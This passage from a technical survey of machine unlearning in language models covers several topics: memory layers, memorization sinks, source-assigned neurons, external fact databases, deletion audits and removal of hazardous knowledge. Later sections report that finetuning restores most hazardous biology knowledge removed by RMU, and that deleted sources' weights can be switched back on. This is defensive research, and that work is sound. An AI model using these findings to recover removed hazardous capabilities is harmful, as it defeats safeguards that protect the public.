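In one run on Qwen2.5-7B, the score was 0.702 when the judge considered only the target fact and 0.534 when it also had the related facts. The related facts cut the score by at least 20 per cent in most settings, and by over 30 per cent in more than half. Some of these percentages exaggerate the problem because many of the methods had barely unlearned anything, so a fall as small as 0.027 to 0.007 counts as a 74 per cent drop.

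The inferences also vary in strength. After a model unlearned that the firm B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto, it retained the claims that the firm was known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owned Brookfield Place. The judge could infer the deleted fact from these two claims, though they only suggest it.

One response is to unlearn the supporting facts as well. For example, a model that has unlearned that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings can still infer it if it retains the fact that they have the same parents. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on two larger models with facts from the Harry Potter novels. It compared unlearning the target alone, the target with every supporting fact found, and the target with a minimum cut. The minimum cut is the set of facts with the lowest total model confidence whose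 removal breaks every known chain of inference.

The table shows the results for one of the five unlearning methods, which lowers the probability of the unwanted answers while continuing to train the model on text it should keep. The first score for each model measures how far the supporting chains have weakened, up to a maximum of 1. The second is the percentage of nearby facts for which the model's answer stayed the same.

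| Facts unlearned | Qwen3.5-27B: chains | Qwen3.5-27B: nearby facts (%) | Gemma4-31B: chains | Gemma4-31B: nearby facts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target only | 0.555 | 94.8 | 0.387 | 92.6 |
| Target and all supporting facts | 0.947 | 61.3 | 0.999 | 19.6 |
| Target and minimum cut | 0.883 | 89.1 | 0.583 | 84.4 |

Removing every supporting fact nearly eliminated the chains in Gemma, but it also changed four fifths of the answers about nearby facts. With two of the other methods, Gemma scored the maximum of 1.000 for forgetting chains but zero on both nearby facts and reasoning, so a badly damaged model can still get the top score for forgetting. The minimum cut was a much better compromise between forgetting the chains and preserving the model's other abilities, especially on Qwen.

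These are hard cases, because Wang and colleagues picked the 100 facts with the most supporting chains for each model. They also couldn't find every chain. Their search kept 1,376 for Gemma, while a search of a reference graph built from the novels kept 2,794. When they raised the number of targets on Qwen from 50 to 200, the average score with the minimum cut fell from 0.99 to 0.73.

Clearing one fact's slots achieves, at best, what the first row of the table describes. That may be enough to pass the strict test, since a model retrained without one passage can draw the same inferences, but it isn't enough to keep a secret.

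### Undoing a logged update

A fact is easiest to delete from a memory layer when sparse memory finetuning put it there, because the developer knows which training step added it and can record what that step changed.

*Amnesiac Machine Learning* (2020) proposed this for neural networks in general. The developer logs which examples each batch contained and how it changed the parameters, and later subtracts the changes from every batch that contained the unwanted data. In a memory layer, let $V_0$ be the table of values before the step that teaches fact A, and let $\Delta_A$ be the change, which is zero outside the selected slots. Then

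$$V_1 = V_0 + \Delta_A, \qquad V_1 - \Delta_A = V_0$$

The log only needs to store the changed rows. An entry for 500 slots, each holding 1,024 two-byte numbers, takes 500 × 1,024 × 2 bytes, or about 1 MB, plus a few kilobytes for the row numbers. A thousand such steps fit in about 1 GB. A document step that changes 10,000 slots needs about 20 MB. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) describes the same kind of log as prohibitive for large language models, because it must store a full set of parameter changes for every step. For a model with 2.3 billion parameters, like Lin and colleagues' model, each entry would take about 4.6 GB, roughly 4,500 times as much as the sparse one.

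Sparse memory finetuning has another advantage for deletion. Subtracting a batch's update removes everything the model learned from that batch, which is a problem if the batch mixed Ruiz's address with 63 unrelated texts. When Lin and colleagues taught single facts, they filled each batch with paraphrases of one fact, so subtracting the update would remove only that fact.

If the update for fact A was the last one, subtracting its changes restores the earlier model, apart from rounding errors in the two-byte numbers. To restore the exact bits, the developer should store the old rows instead of the differences.

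Subtracting a fact's logged change can fail to undo its effect once training continues. Suppose a slot holds a single number, starting at 0, and each training step moves it halfway to a target. Fact A has the target 4, so the slot moves to 2 and the log records +2. Fact B has the target 6, so the slot moves from 2 to 4, and the log again records +2. Subtracting A's change leaves 2, but training only on B would have moved the slot from 0 to 3. B's step was smaller because A had already moved the slot part of the way to 6, and the subtraction doesn't correct for that.

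In general, if the step for B has learning rate $\eta$ and gradient $g_B$, the two results are

$$V_{\text{undone}} = V_0 - \eta\, g_B(V_0 + \Delta_A), \qquad V_{\text{retrained}} = V_0 - \eta\, g_B(V_0)$$

and they differ by $-\eta\,[g_B(V_0 + \Delta_A) - g_B(V_0)]$. *Amnesiac Machine Learning* acknowledges this gap, and *Evaluating Machine Unlearning via Epistemic Uncertainty* (2022) describes the method as imperfect and "without guarantees".

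A memory layer can sometimes remove the difference. If the batch for B reads none of the slots that A changed, $g_B$ is the same with or without A. Leaving those slots untrained isn't enough, because if B reads them, they still affect the model's output and therefore the gradients of the slots that B does train. In a model with one memory layer and fixed keys, the developer could use the access log to check whether any later batch read A's slots.

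Long runs will seldom pass that check. If reads were spread evenly, a batch that read 1,000 of a million slots would have about a 61 per cent chance of missing all 500 of A's slots, and ten such batches would have less than a 1 per cent chance of all missing them. TF-IDF raises these chances by choosing rarely used slots, but many batches read far more than 1,000 slots, and later facts may concern the same subject.

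The optimizer can retain traces of the fact too. *Form and Function* (2026) examined an optimizer that stores information from its recent steps to compute the next one. Even after everything computed from the deleted data had left this store, the optimizer's state still differed from that of a run without the data. The best practical remedy was to replay part of training, which rebuilt both the parameters and the optimizer's state. AdamW's running averages could cause a similar problem, which plain SGD would avoid.

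The developer can also delete fact A exactly by replay if the old rows were saved. This involves restoring the table to its state just before fact A, then repeating the later batches without it. That takes 100 steps if A was the 900th of 1,000 facts, and nearly the whole run if A was the first.

No published study seems to have tested any of these procedures on a memory layer. Even the exact version would remove only what finetuning added, so anything learned in pretraining would remain.

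### Clearing slots that pretraining filled

For a fact from pretraining, the developer has no log and must first guess which slots are involved. The developer can then clear a slot by setting its value to zero, or by removing its key as well. In the toy memory from the start, the query (2, 1) reads slots 3 and 1 and gets about (2.92, 0.54). If the developer only sets the value of slot 3 to zero, the slot still takes 73 per cent of the weight but contributes nothing, and the result shrinks to (0, 0.54). If the developer also removes the key, slot 2 takes its place and the result becomes about (0.27, 1.73), which includes a value that training never combined with this query in that way.

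Either option also affects other text. The unrelated query (1, 3) also reads slot 3, so zeroing that slot's value changes the query's result from (3.19, 0.27) to (0.27, 0.27).

The larger difficulty is that the rest of the network may hold other copies of the fact. Without a direct test of clearing a memory layer's slots, nobody knows how much of the fact would remain.

*Learning with Unlearning* (2026) found that in ordinary image classifiers, 59 to 95 per cent of the used capacity lay in weights that mattered both for the data to forget and for the data to keep. Deleting only the weights specific to the unwanted data "would therefore touch almost nothing". A memory layer should separate knowledge better, but its general-purpose slots raise the same problem.

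Deletion is easier when each memory entry corresponds to a known training example. *Models Designed to Forget* (2026) describes an image classifier with a memory bank that contains one key and value per training image. To unlearn an image, the developer deletes its entry. During training, the method sometimes replaces an image's own entry with a combination of 2 to 16 neighbouring entries, so that the classifier learns to work without that entry. The slots in a language model's memory layer have no such correspondence to individual examples, because training determines what goes into them.

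The nearest test in a language model seems to be the one on Monet, which Jungwoo Park and other researchers presented in December 2024. Monet has a great many very small experts, and the researchers switched off groups of them associated with a subject, which is a much larger target than an address. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) make the same point in *Memorization Sinks* about mixture-of-experts models in general, saying that the evidence of separation is for broad attributes such as language or topic. They wanted to separate individual texts, and concluded that this separation has to be built in during training.

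### Memorization sinks

Their first experiment showed why it is hard to do afterwards. They trained a small model on 20,000 children's stories, plus 100 stories that they repeated 128 times so that the model memorised them. In a second version, they attached strings of random tokens to the repeated stories. They then used two standard methods to find and switch off the neurons responsible, where a neuron is one entry of a feedforward layer, with its key and value. Both methods damaged the model more when they removed memory of ordinary stories than when they removed the random strings. The model seems to memorise ordinary prose partly with the same neurons that it uses to write prose.

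As a remedy, Ghosal and colleagues reserved some neurons for the repeated stories and let only those neurons learn from them, but this failed in two ways. The model learned less about language, because most of its neurons never trained on the repeated stories. Removing the reserved neurons also harmed the model, and did more harm the longer the model had trained.

They explain the second failure with a proof for a simple linear network. Let $f_d$ be the network after the removal of the memorising neuron, and $\hat{f}$ a network that never saw the memorised text. After $N$ further training steps with learning rate $\gamma$,

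$$\|f_d(x) - \hat{f}(x)\| \geq N\gamma(1-\gamma)^N c^2\,\|x\|$$

where $c$ is the smallest similarity between any two texts. The cause is the same as in the undo. The memorising neuron contributes to the output on later texts, which changes the error that the other neurons learn from. The paper's informal summary has the gap growing in proportion to $N$, but the bound itself peaks after about $1/\gamma$ steps and then declines, so it doesn't prove that the gap keeps growing.

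They propose memorization sinks as an alternative. In the small model, 70 per cent of the neurons in each feedforward layer are active for every text. The other 30 per cent form a pool of sinks. A fixed rule uses each text's identifier to select 30 per cent of the pool, and only those sinks are active whenever the model trains on that text. Both the shared neurons and the active sinks learn from the text. After training, the developer removes the whole pool.

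Nothing forces the memorised text into the sinks. They retain it better because fewer other texts overwrite them. For a text that the model sees $k$ times in $N$ steps, the proof gives an upper limit on the support that the shared neurons lend to its next token, and a lower limit for the sinks:

$$\text{shared} \leq \gamma k(1 - c_{\min}) - \gamma(N-k)\,\epsilon\, c_{\min}$$

$$\text{sinks} \geq \gamma k(1 - c_{\max}) - \gamma(N-k)\,p\,\epsilon\, c_{\max}$$

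Here $\epsilon$ is the similarity between texts, $c_{\min}$ and $c_{\max}$ are limits on the probabilities the model assigns, and $p$ is the share of other texts for which a given sink is active. The second term in each line is the amount that other texts erase. With $p = 0.3$, other texts interrupt the sinks less than a third as often as they interrupt the shared neurons. Once the sinks predict the text well, the model's error on it is small, so the shared neurons learn little more from it.

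The removal was only partial. In the small model, the loss on the repeated stories rose to about 66 per cent of its level in a model that hadn't memorised them. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, trained mostly on web text, removing the sinks closed at least half of the gap in loss between memorised and new stories. The larger models still benefited from seeing the stories repeatedly, and matched or outperformed models that had seen each story once.

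The method also relies on accurate identifiers. It tolerated wrong ones for up to 10 per cent of the repetitions, but worked much less well when half were wrong. Because the developer removes all the sinks together, the method cannot delete one text and keep the rest.

### Neurons assigned by source

*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) extends the design to models called NULLs, from which a developer can delete one source at a time. A source can be a document, a publisher or a cluster of texts on one topic, and its name determines which sinks it uses.

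Their main model has 1 billion parameters and was trained on about 6 million Wikipedia articles, each treated as a separate source. Every feedforward layer has 500 shared neurons and 8,000 sinks, and each article uses 100 of those sinks. To answer a question, the model needs the right article's sinks to be active. To unlearn an article, the developer blocks it from being selected, and the model uses the sinks of the most similar remaining article instead.

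Ghosal and colleagues tested this with fill-in-the-blank questions and a truth ratio that is the inverse of TOFU's, so a value above 1 means that the model prefers the right answer. They also trained a model without the target articles, which makes this a much closer approach to the strict test than most unlearning studies attempt. The facts fell into three groups:

- The model lost facts that appeared only in the deleted article and that the retrained model couldn't answer.
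- It kept facts that appeared only in that article but that the retrained model could still predict from other knowledge.
- It kept facts that other articles also contained.

On average, the scores were close to the retrained model's in all three groups. Two gradient-based methods that modify a finished model erased the shared facts about as fast as the facts they were meant to remove.

In a second model, the seven Harry Potter books were one source among 5,001. With the books' sinks off, its loss on the text matched that of a model trained without the books. Prompts optimised to extract the text worked about equally well on both models. When finetuned on part of the books, both learned the rest at about the same pace, whereas ten steps of finetuning were enough to reverse a standard unlearning method.

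These tests all leave the deleted source's weights in the file. Someone with the file and the code that makes the selections could switch the Harry Potter weights back on. This hardly matters if users can reach the model only through a company's website, but this kind of deletion fails the strict test for a model that anyone can download.

The researchers mention a permanent version that sets the source's sink neurons to zero, but they didn't test it. The likely problem is that articles share sinks. With 6 million articles and 100 of 8,000 sinks for each, every sink serves about 75,000 articles. Zeroing one article's sinks would also zero at least one sink for about 72 per cent of the others, though usually only one or two of their 100. Zeroing the sinks of 55 articles would zero half the pool.

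Sharing sinks causes problems even when none are zeroed. In a test on a quarter of Wikipedia, the researchers kept the number of sinks per article fixed and shrank the pool, so that articles shared more of them. With an article's sinks on, the model remembered less of it, because other articles overwrote those sinks more often. With the sinks off, the model remembered slightly more than a retrained model did. That difference measures leakage, the knowledge of an article that reached the shared neurons. Leakage grew with the overlap but stayed small. Giving each article more sinks at the same overlap had no consistent effect on leakage, but it raised the average truth ratio with the sinks on from about 1 with 50 sinks to about 5.8 with 250.

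The separation seems to do little harm to general ability. Across four standard tests, the model averaged 56.0 per cent, compared with 55.5 for an ordinary model of the same size. Both scores are modest, and nobody has tried the design on a much larger model or checked whether the separation remains after the further training that turns a language model into an assistant.

The developer must also define the sources before pretraining. Labelling text by publisher would suit a copyright claim but not a request from Ruiz, whose address might be in one document out of thousands. If several sources contain the address, the shared neurons will probably learn it, because the design sends widely repeated information there. Labelling by dangerous subject is also possible, but the developer would have to recognise the relevant text in advance. Choosing the sinks for an ordinary question is also difficult.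 The main experiments supplied the correct article, whereas a deployed model would have to compare the question with each source and pick the closest. The researchers leave questions that span several sources to future work.

### A store that is a plain sum

The undo fails because later updates depend on earlier ones. If each item's contribution were independent of the others, subtraction would be exact in any order. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* mentions older methods that rely on this independence. They keep sums over the training data, subtract the deleted records' share and then update the model.

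Fountzoulas (2026), in *Kathleen Remembers*, built a small language model with a memory of this kind. Kathleen reads text one byte at a time, and its memory is a single vector of 2,048 numbers. At each position, it combines a key for the preceding bytes with a vector for the current byte, and adds the product to the memory:

$$\text{mem} = \sum_t \beta_t\,(\text{key}_{t-1} \circledast \text{value}_t)$$

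The symbol $\circledast$ stands for circular convolution, a way of multiplying two vectors that the model can approximately reverse using the key. The keys and values come from random vectors that are drawn once and never trained. A small trained network takes the last 16 bytes as input and sets $\beta_t$, the strength of the write. None of these quantities depends on what the memory already contains, so the developer can recompute the terms for one fact and subtract them.

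In the test, each text contained five facts, and Fountzoulas erased one. Chance is 3.8 per cent.

| Length of text | Recall before | Erased fact | Other four facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 bytes | 82.5% | 4.3% | 84.1% |
| 2,048 bytes | 81.0% | 3.1% | 84.5% |

The other facts became slightly easier to recall, presumably because the erased one no longer interfered with them. When Fountzoulas used the memory alone, recall of the erased fact was also at chance, so the rest of the network was not masking an answer still stored in the memory. The same subtraction can trace an answer to its source. When each fact was erased in turn, the one whose erasure most lowered the score of the model's answer was the right source for every correct byte.

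Fountzoulas presents this as the kind of guaranteed forgetting that privacy law requires of deployed models, but the memory holds only facts from the text the model is currently reading. This memory is closer to an outside database than to knowledge in trained weights, and the subtraction wouldn't remove anything the model had learned in training. The experiments also used tiny models, with at most 3.4 million parameters, and the erasure test used artificial text with planted facts.

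A later version of the memory no longer stores a plain sum of its writes. On long texts, the accumulated writes interfered with ordinary prediction, so Fountzoulas made each new write shrink everything already stored. That fixed the interference, but erasing a fact exactly would also require restoring what that fact's writes had shrunk.

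## Does deletion work when facts sit in an outside database?

If Ana Ruiz's address were only a row in a database, the developer could meet her request by deleting the row. Connecting a database to an ordinary model isn't enough, because the model may also have learned the address from its training text. *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2025) therefore changes pretraining so that the model looks up specific facts and has little need to memorise them. The conference version, *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2026), calls the result a limited memory language model.

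### One sentence in training and in use

Take the sentence "Napoleon was born on August 15, 1769." Before pretraining, a separate language model (the annotator) inserts a database lookup just before the date. The text then has these parts:

| Part | Content | Counts towards the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the sentence | Napoleon was born on | Yes |
| Query | Napoleon, Birth Date | Yes |
| Returned value and closing marker | August 15, 1769 | No |
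| Rest of the sentence | August 15, 1769 | Yes |

The training loss is the usual one with some positions left out:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t \in T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $T$ contains every position except those of the returned value and its closing marker. The date at the end of the sentence is also in $T$, but the model can copy it from the returned value it has just read. An ordinary model could improve its prediction of the date only by memorising it. The limited memory model instead learns when to write a query, what to put in it and how to use the answer.

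Zhao and colleagues also used the annotator's lookups to build the database. They collected 54.6 million entries from about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. Each entry consists of an entity, a relation and a value.

When a user later asks about Napoleon, the model writes "Napoleon was born on" and then the query. The system pauses the model, converts the query into a vector and inserts the value of the most similar entry. If no entry reaches a cosine similarity of 0.6, it inserts "unknown". Because the match is approximate, a query for "Date of Birth" can match an entry stored under "Birth Date".

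Deleting the entry removes the date from the database, but the weights still reflect the query because it was part of the training text. A model trained on Ruiz's staff directory might therefore still try to look up her address after the developer deleted it. This would fail the strict test of deletion, but it would matter much less than revealing the address.

Whether deletion works depends largely on how much of the values themselves the weights retain. Zhao and colleagues switched off the database of a model with 382 million parameters. Its FactScore, the percentage of claims in its generated biographies that a reference source supports, fell from 31.9 to 12.8, slightly below the 14.0 of an ordinary model trained on the same text. Its score on T-REx, which asks for the missing end of a factual sentence, fell from 58.1 to 38.5 per cent, compared with 52.0 for the ordinary model. Context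 makes some T-REx answers easy to guess, but 38.5 per cent is too high to suggest that the weights hold no facts, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some knowledge remains there.

### Co-LMLM: queries without words

*CO-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, July 2026) replaced the written query with a vector. When the model produces a marker for a fact, the system uses the model's last-layer vector at that marker as the query. It finds the most similar stored key and inserts that key's value, a short piece of text. To build the store, the researchers ran the trained model over the annotated corpus and saved its vector at every marked fact. The store therefore has vector keys, like a memory layer, but its values are readable and each comes from a known document.

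For the search to work, the vector at a fact has to represent what the text needs at that point. The annotators therefore write a question for each fact, such as "When was Stefan Gierowski born?", and training brings the vectors for the fact and its question together. One half of this objective is

$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{\exp(f_i \cdot q_i / \tau)}{\sum_k \exp(f_i \cdot q_k / \tau)}$$

where $f_i$ is the vector at fact $i$, $q_i$ is the vector for its question, the sum covers all the questions in the batch, and $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss separates good matches from poor ones. The loss is low when a fact's vector is much closer to its own question than to the others. The other half starts from the question and compares it with all the facts. Training adds the average of the two halves, multiplied by 0.25, to the ordinary loss on the unmasked text.

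Feldman and colleagues tested deletion on TOFU. They added facts about the invented authors to the store of a 360-million-parameter model, finetuned the model on the annotated questions, and then deleted the entries for 5 per cent of the authors. Forget quality was above 0.05, which means there was no significant difference from a model that had never trained on those authors. The model's usefulness on other questions did not fall. By comparison, negative preference optimization (NPO), which trains a model away from unwanted answers, reduced usefulness.

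The result favours deletion from a database, but the comparison isn't perfectly matched because NPO started from a different model of the same size. Zhao and colleagues had obtained a similar result with written queries, but they warn that scores based on answer probabilities, which include forget quality, are not directly comparable between the two kinds of model.

Feldman and colleagues then prevented the model from producing the markers that start a lookup. The table gives scores for their 360-million-parameter model and an ordinary model of the same size, both trained on the same Wikipedia and web text.

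| Test | Ordinary model | Co-LMLM | Co-LMLM, retrieval off |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 18.6 | 36.9 | 9.2 |
| PopQA (rare entities) | 18.9 | 50.6 | 17.3 |
| SimpleQA | 1.3 | 21.7 | 0.5 |
| T-REx | 50.5 | 54.5 | 33.3 |
| FactScore | 11.9 | 33.3 | 16.2 |

The model clearly depends on its database, and on TriviaQA it answers only half as many questions from its weights as the ordinary model does. On PopQA, however, it scores almost as well, so either it memorised nearly as much about rare entities or both models mostly guessed. Switching retrieval off also forces the model to write in a way it was not trained to, which could hide knowledge that a determined user might extract.

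### An audit of 12,228 deletions

A single forgetting score can't distinguish between two reasons a deleted fact may survive: the weights contain it, or the database still supplies it by another route. In *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, Raeesi and Roed (July 2026) separated the two by testing the released 382-million-parameter model, which uses written queries. They asked the model about each fact with the database full, with the fact deleted, and with the fact deleted and retrieval off. Each deletion removed the fact's main entry and every entry that stated the same fact under a known alias.

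If $o$ is the deleted answer, and $Y_{\text{on}}(f)$ and $Y_{\text{off}}(f)$ are the model's answers about fact $f$ after deletion, with retrieval on and off, their two measures are

$$L(f) = \mathbb{1}[Y_{\text{off}}(f) = o]$$

$$R(f) = \mathbb{1}[Y_{\text{on}}(f) = o \text{ and } Y_{\text{off}}(f) \neq o]$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. $L$ measures leakage, meaning answers the model can give from its weights alone. $R$ counts answers the model gets right only with retrieval.

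The audit used facts from the released database and from twelve small databases about countries, politicians and sports. Each of these three subjects had four versions:

- The base version has one entry per fact, such as "United States, Capital, Washington, D.C."
- The alias version files the same facts only under other names for the entity and relation.
- The collision version adds similar entries with different answers, such as "United States, Largest City, New York City".
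- The noise version adds differently worded entries with the same answer, such as "Government of United States, Seat of Government, Washington, D.C."

Raeesi and Roed tested deletion by prompting the model for each of 2,038 facts in six forms, including direct questions, paraphrases and unfinished sentences, for a total of 12,228 tests. The last column below is $L + R$.

| Database | Correct before deletion (%) | Still correct after deletion (%) |
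|---|---|---|
| Released | about 46 | 0.7 |
| Base | about 33 | 3.7 |
| Alias | about 33 | 6.2 |
| Collision | about 46 | 7.2 |
| Noise | about 33 | 13.6 |

Leakage was only 0.11 per cent, or about 14 answers out of 12,228, and nearly all of these came through retrieval. For example, after Raeesi and Roed deleted the entry for the US capital from the noise version, the search returned the entry for the seat of government, and the model answered "Washington, D.C." In the collision version, the search returned the entry for the largest city, and the model answered "New York City". That answer keeps the deleted fact hidden, but it gives the user a plausible falsehood instead of saying that the model has no answer.

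The wording of the prompt made little difference to what survived. Across the six prompt forms, the average overlap between the model's answer and the correct one ranged from 17 to 57 per cent before deletion and from about 7 to 10 per cent afterwards. The model and the deletion procedure were also the same throughout, so the large differences between databases must come mainly from their other entries. Raeesi and Roed therefore conclude that the boundary of forgetting is "drawn primarily by the database administrator rather than by the model". The administrator decides which entries count as the same fact and whether to remove those that imply it. The entry for the seat of government is a simple example of the problem from the previous section, where a user can infer a deleted fact from related ones.

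The averages probably understate how bad the retrieval problem can be. In three of the twelve small databases, the model answered almost nothing correctly even before deletion, so there were almost no correct answers that could survive it. In the noise version of the countries database, the model still answered 45.6 per cent of direct questions correctly through retrieval after deletion.

However, the audit made deleted answers more likely to survive by inserting the closest entry, instead of "unknown", when no entry reached the similarity threshold. The closest remaining entry can happen to have the same value as the deleted one, as when two countries share a currency. This may explain why some answers survived even in the base version, where each fact had only one entry. A stricter search would probably return fewer deleted answers, but it would also reject some useful matches.

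The near-zero leakage should also be treated with some caution, because an answer counted as a leak only if it matched the deleted one exactly. With retrieval off, the model's continuations of unfinished sentences about countries in the base version contained an average of 18 per cent of the words in the correct answer, usually among many other words. Some of these matches may be common words, but others may be real knowledge that the strict scoring missed. The T-REx test, which accepts the right word anywhere among the first five, suggested much more knowledge in a model of the same design and size. So the audit shows that the weights seldom produce an exact answer by themselves, but it does not show that they contain almost nothing about the facts.

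Raeesi and Roed suggest deleting every entry within a set distance of the target. This would catch many paraphrases, but it could also remove the entry for the largest city when the target is the capital. They also propose storing aliases as pointers to one record, so that deleting the record removes them all. That would help with alternative names, but not with separate facts that imply the same answer.

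### How entries compare with trained slots

The two kinds of store differ most in how easily a person can work with their contents.

| | Database entry | Trained memory slot |
|---|---|---|
| Readable in plain words? | Yes | No, its value is a list of numbers |
| Can be deleted singly? | Yes, without changing other entries | Yes, but several facts may use the same slot |
| What remains in the weights? | Facts the annotator missed or left out, and some it marked | Unknown, since the rest of the network trains on the same text |
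| Main cost | An external search, which may fail or come too late | Extra parameters, with a lookup inside the network |

The advantage of a database is that a developer can read an entry before deciding whether to change it. Memory layers and n-gram tables can't be inspected directly, as Feldman and colleagues point out. They also write that neither can be edited directly, but EngramEdit has since shown that a developer can correct facts through an n-gram table.

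Deleting one entry may not remove a fact from Co-LMLM, because its store contains a separate entry for every marked mention of that fact. The Wikipedia store has about 240 million entries, and the larger one, which includes web text, has 2.2 billion. Each entry links to its source, so it is easy to delete a whole document, but finding every statement of one fact is harder. The audit tested only the earlier design, so nobody knows how often Co-LMLM would find a deleted answer in another entry.

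Which facts stay in the weights depends heavily on which ones the annotators miss. In a check of 25 Wikipedia passages, Feldman and colleagues found that their annotators missed only 19 of 723 facts. Even a low miss rate could leave millions of facts unmarked in a large corpus, and the model would train on them in the ordinary way. Some of the generated questions also revealed facts that appeared later in the same document, which could teach those facts to the model.

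Storing facts outside the model seems to reduce its general ability very little. On five tests of language understanding, Co-LMLM averaged 55.1 per cent and the ordinary model 55.0. When both were trained only on Wikipedia, Co-LMLM scored 40.6 and the ordinary model 41.8. Co-LMLM took 2.2 milliseconds to prepare a query, while a variant that wrote its questions out in words took 28.6. Neither figure includes the search. A store with billions of entries needs a lot of memory, and the researchers had to compress the keys further to fit the largest one.

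Search errors are a more serious problem. Of 45 wrong answers in a sample of 100 PopQA questions, 32 followed a search that returned the wrong text, and 12 occurred because the model didn't search for the right thing or didn't search at all. Forcing a search before every answer raised the TriviaQA score from 36.9 to 43.3 per cent. On PopQA, the same change corrected 101 answers but made 63 correct answers wrong. Feldman and colleagues also tested ordinary retrieval by giving the ordinary model four Wikipedia passages per question. It scored 42.5 per cent on TriviaQA, beating Co-LMLM without forced searches, but lost to Co-LMLM on PopQA, with 33.9 per cent. The stronger reason to prefer Co-LMLM is that its weights memorise less, which makes deleting facts from the store useful.

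Co-LMLM's keys come from the model's own vectors, so finetuning can change the queries while the stored keys stay the same. Memory layers share this problem. Feldman and colleagues leave open how to update the store after finetuning. A developer could run the finetuned model over the whole corpus again, but repeating that for every update would take a lot of compute.

### Small models and short facts

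The largest model that either group pretrained in this way has 382 million parameters. Zhao and colleagues also used a model with 1 billion parameters for TOFU, but it had already gone through ordinary pretraining, so the test showed only that finetuning could keep invented facts in a database. A larger model can memorise a fact from fewer examples, so errors by the annotator might leave more knowledge in its weights, but nobody has tested this.

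The design is also limited to knowledge that fits in a short entry. In the first version, each entry stores only an entity, a relation and a value. Co-LMLM accepts any short span of text, including a brief description of what a piece of software does. But its annotation rules leave out common knowledge, dictionary definitions, most mathematics and actions that follow from someone's role. The model has to learn these in its weights, so deleting entries can't remove them.

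Skills are even harder to store in an outside database. An entry can give the temperature for one step of a laboratory procedure, but a chemist also needs to know why the step works and what to do when it fails. A model learns this understanding from many texts, and no single span of text contains it. Deleting the temperature would remove one detail, but the model might still work out a suitable value or help the user find one.

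## Can hazardous knowledge be confined to removable parameters?

A developer can search a corpus for Ana Ruiz's address because it is a single string. Knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon or attack a computer network is harder to search for, because it is a body of methods that a model can pick up from many texts that each look harmless. Much of it is also dual-use, meaning it has both good and bad uses. A vaccine laboratory, for example, needs a lot of the same virology as someone planning a biological attack.

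Harmless and hazardous knowledge also overlap inside the model. Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, explains that harmless and hazardous questions in one field share vocabulary, so the early and middle layers represent them similarly, and the differences appear mainly in later layers. A change meant to remove the hazardous knowledge can therefore also damage the model's knowledge of ordinary science.

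Labeling the training data is another obstacle. To remove a subject, a developer has to know which training texts cover it, but a pretraining corpus is too large for people to read. Automatic classifiers label the texts instead, and they make mistakes. A hazardous passage may also appear in the middle of an article about something else.

### Testing for hazardous knowledge

The usual test is WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of four-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced it, and newer work such as *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) still uses it. WMDP's creators removed sensitive details before publishing it, as Lee, Han and Yun (2026) note in *Mark, Don't Erase*. A score therefore measures background knowledge rather than the ability to cause harm.

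A model that guesses gets 25 per cent of the answers right. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, therefore measure removal as a share of the score above chance:

$$\text{share removed} = \frac{W_{\text{before}} - W_{\text{after}}}{W_{\text{before}} - 25}$$

where $W$ is the percentage of correct answers. A fall from 65 to 35 per cent, for example, removes three quarters of the score above chance.

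### Filtering the data or unlearning afterwards

The most direct remedy is to leave hazardous text out of pretraining. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that models pretrained without text on dual-use biology kept their general abilities, contained little knowledge of hazardous biology, and withstood long attempts to add it afterwards.

However, filtering also discards a lot of harmless text. The classifier from that study can catch 98 per cent of hazardous biology, according to *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), but then only 44 per cent of what it flags is hazardous, and removing all the flagged text discards over 8 per cent of the training data. Filtering also produces one model for everyone, so the vaccine laboratory loses the knowledge too. If the developer later changes the definition of "hazardous", they have to pretrain the model again.

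Unlearning after training takes far less compute. The standard method is representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Jin and colleagues write as

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{hazardous}}\|h - c\,u\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{general}}\|h - h_{\text{original}}\|^2$$

Here $h$ is a token's vector at one chosen layer, $h_{\text{original}}$ is that vector in the original model, $u$ is a fixed random direction, $c$ sets how far training pushes $h$ along $u$, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second term. Training moves the vectors for hazardous text towards a meaningless direction and keeps those for general text where they were.

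Ordinary finetuning can reverse most of RMU's effect. On Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters, RMU reduced the WMDP biology score from 83.2 to 44.1 per cent, removing about 67 per cent of the score above chance. It left the score on MMLU, the broad test of knowledge, at 82.4. Jin and colleagues then finetuned the model on general instructions, without the life-science material. The biology score rose to 78.3, so only about 8 per cent of the original score above chance was still missing. Most of the knowledge had presumably stayed in the weights. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) describes such recovery as a common problem with unlearning.

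Results also vary by subject. *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024) reports that RMU removed biology and cybersecurity knowledge from the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model but left its chemistry score intact.

Protecting neighbouring science more strictly can weaken the removal of hazardous knowledge. Ronchetti uses algebra similar to AlphaEdit's to confine changes to directions that a model hardly uses for harmless questions in the same field. With the version that edits weights directly, two small models still answered at least 99.6 per cent of the matched harmless questions correctly. One model's WMDP cybersecurity score fell from 38.4 to 31.5, losing about half of its margin above chance, but the other's fell only from 41.1 to 39.1.

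### Reserving parameters before training: SGTM

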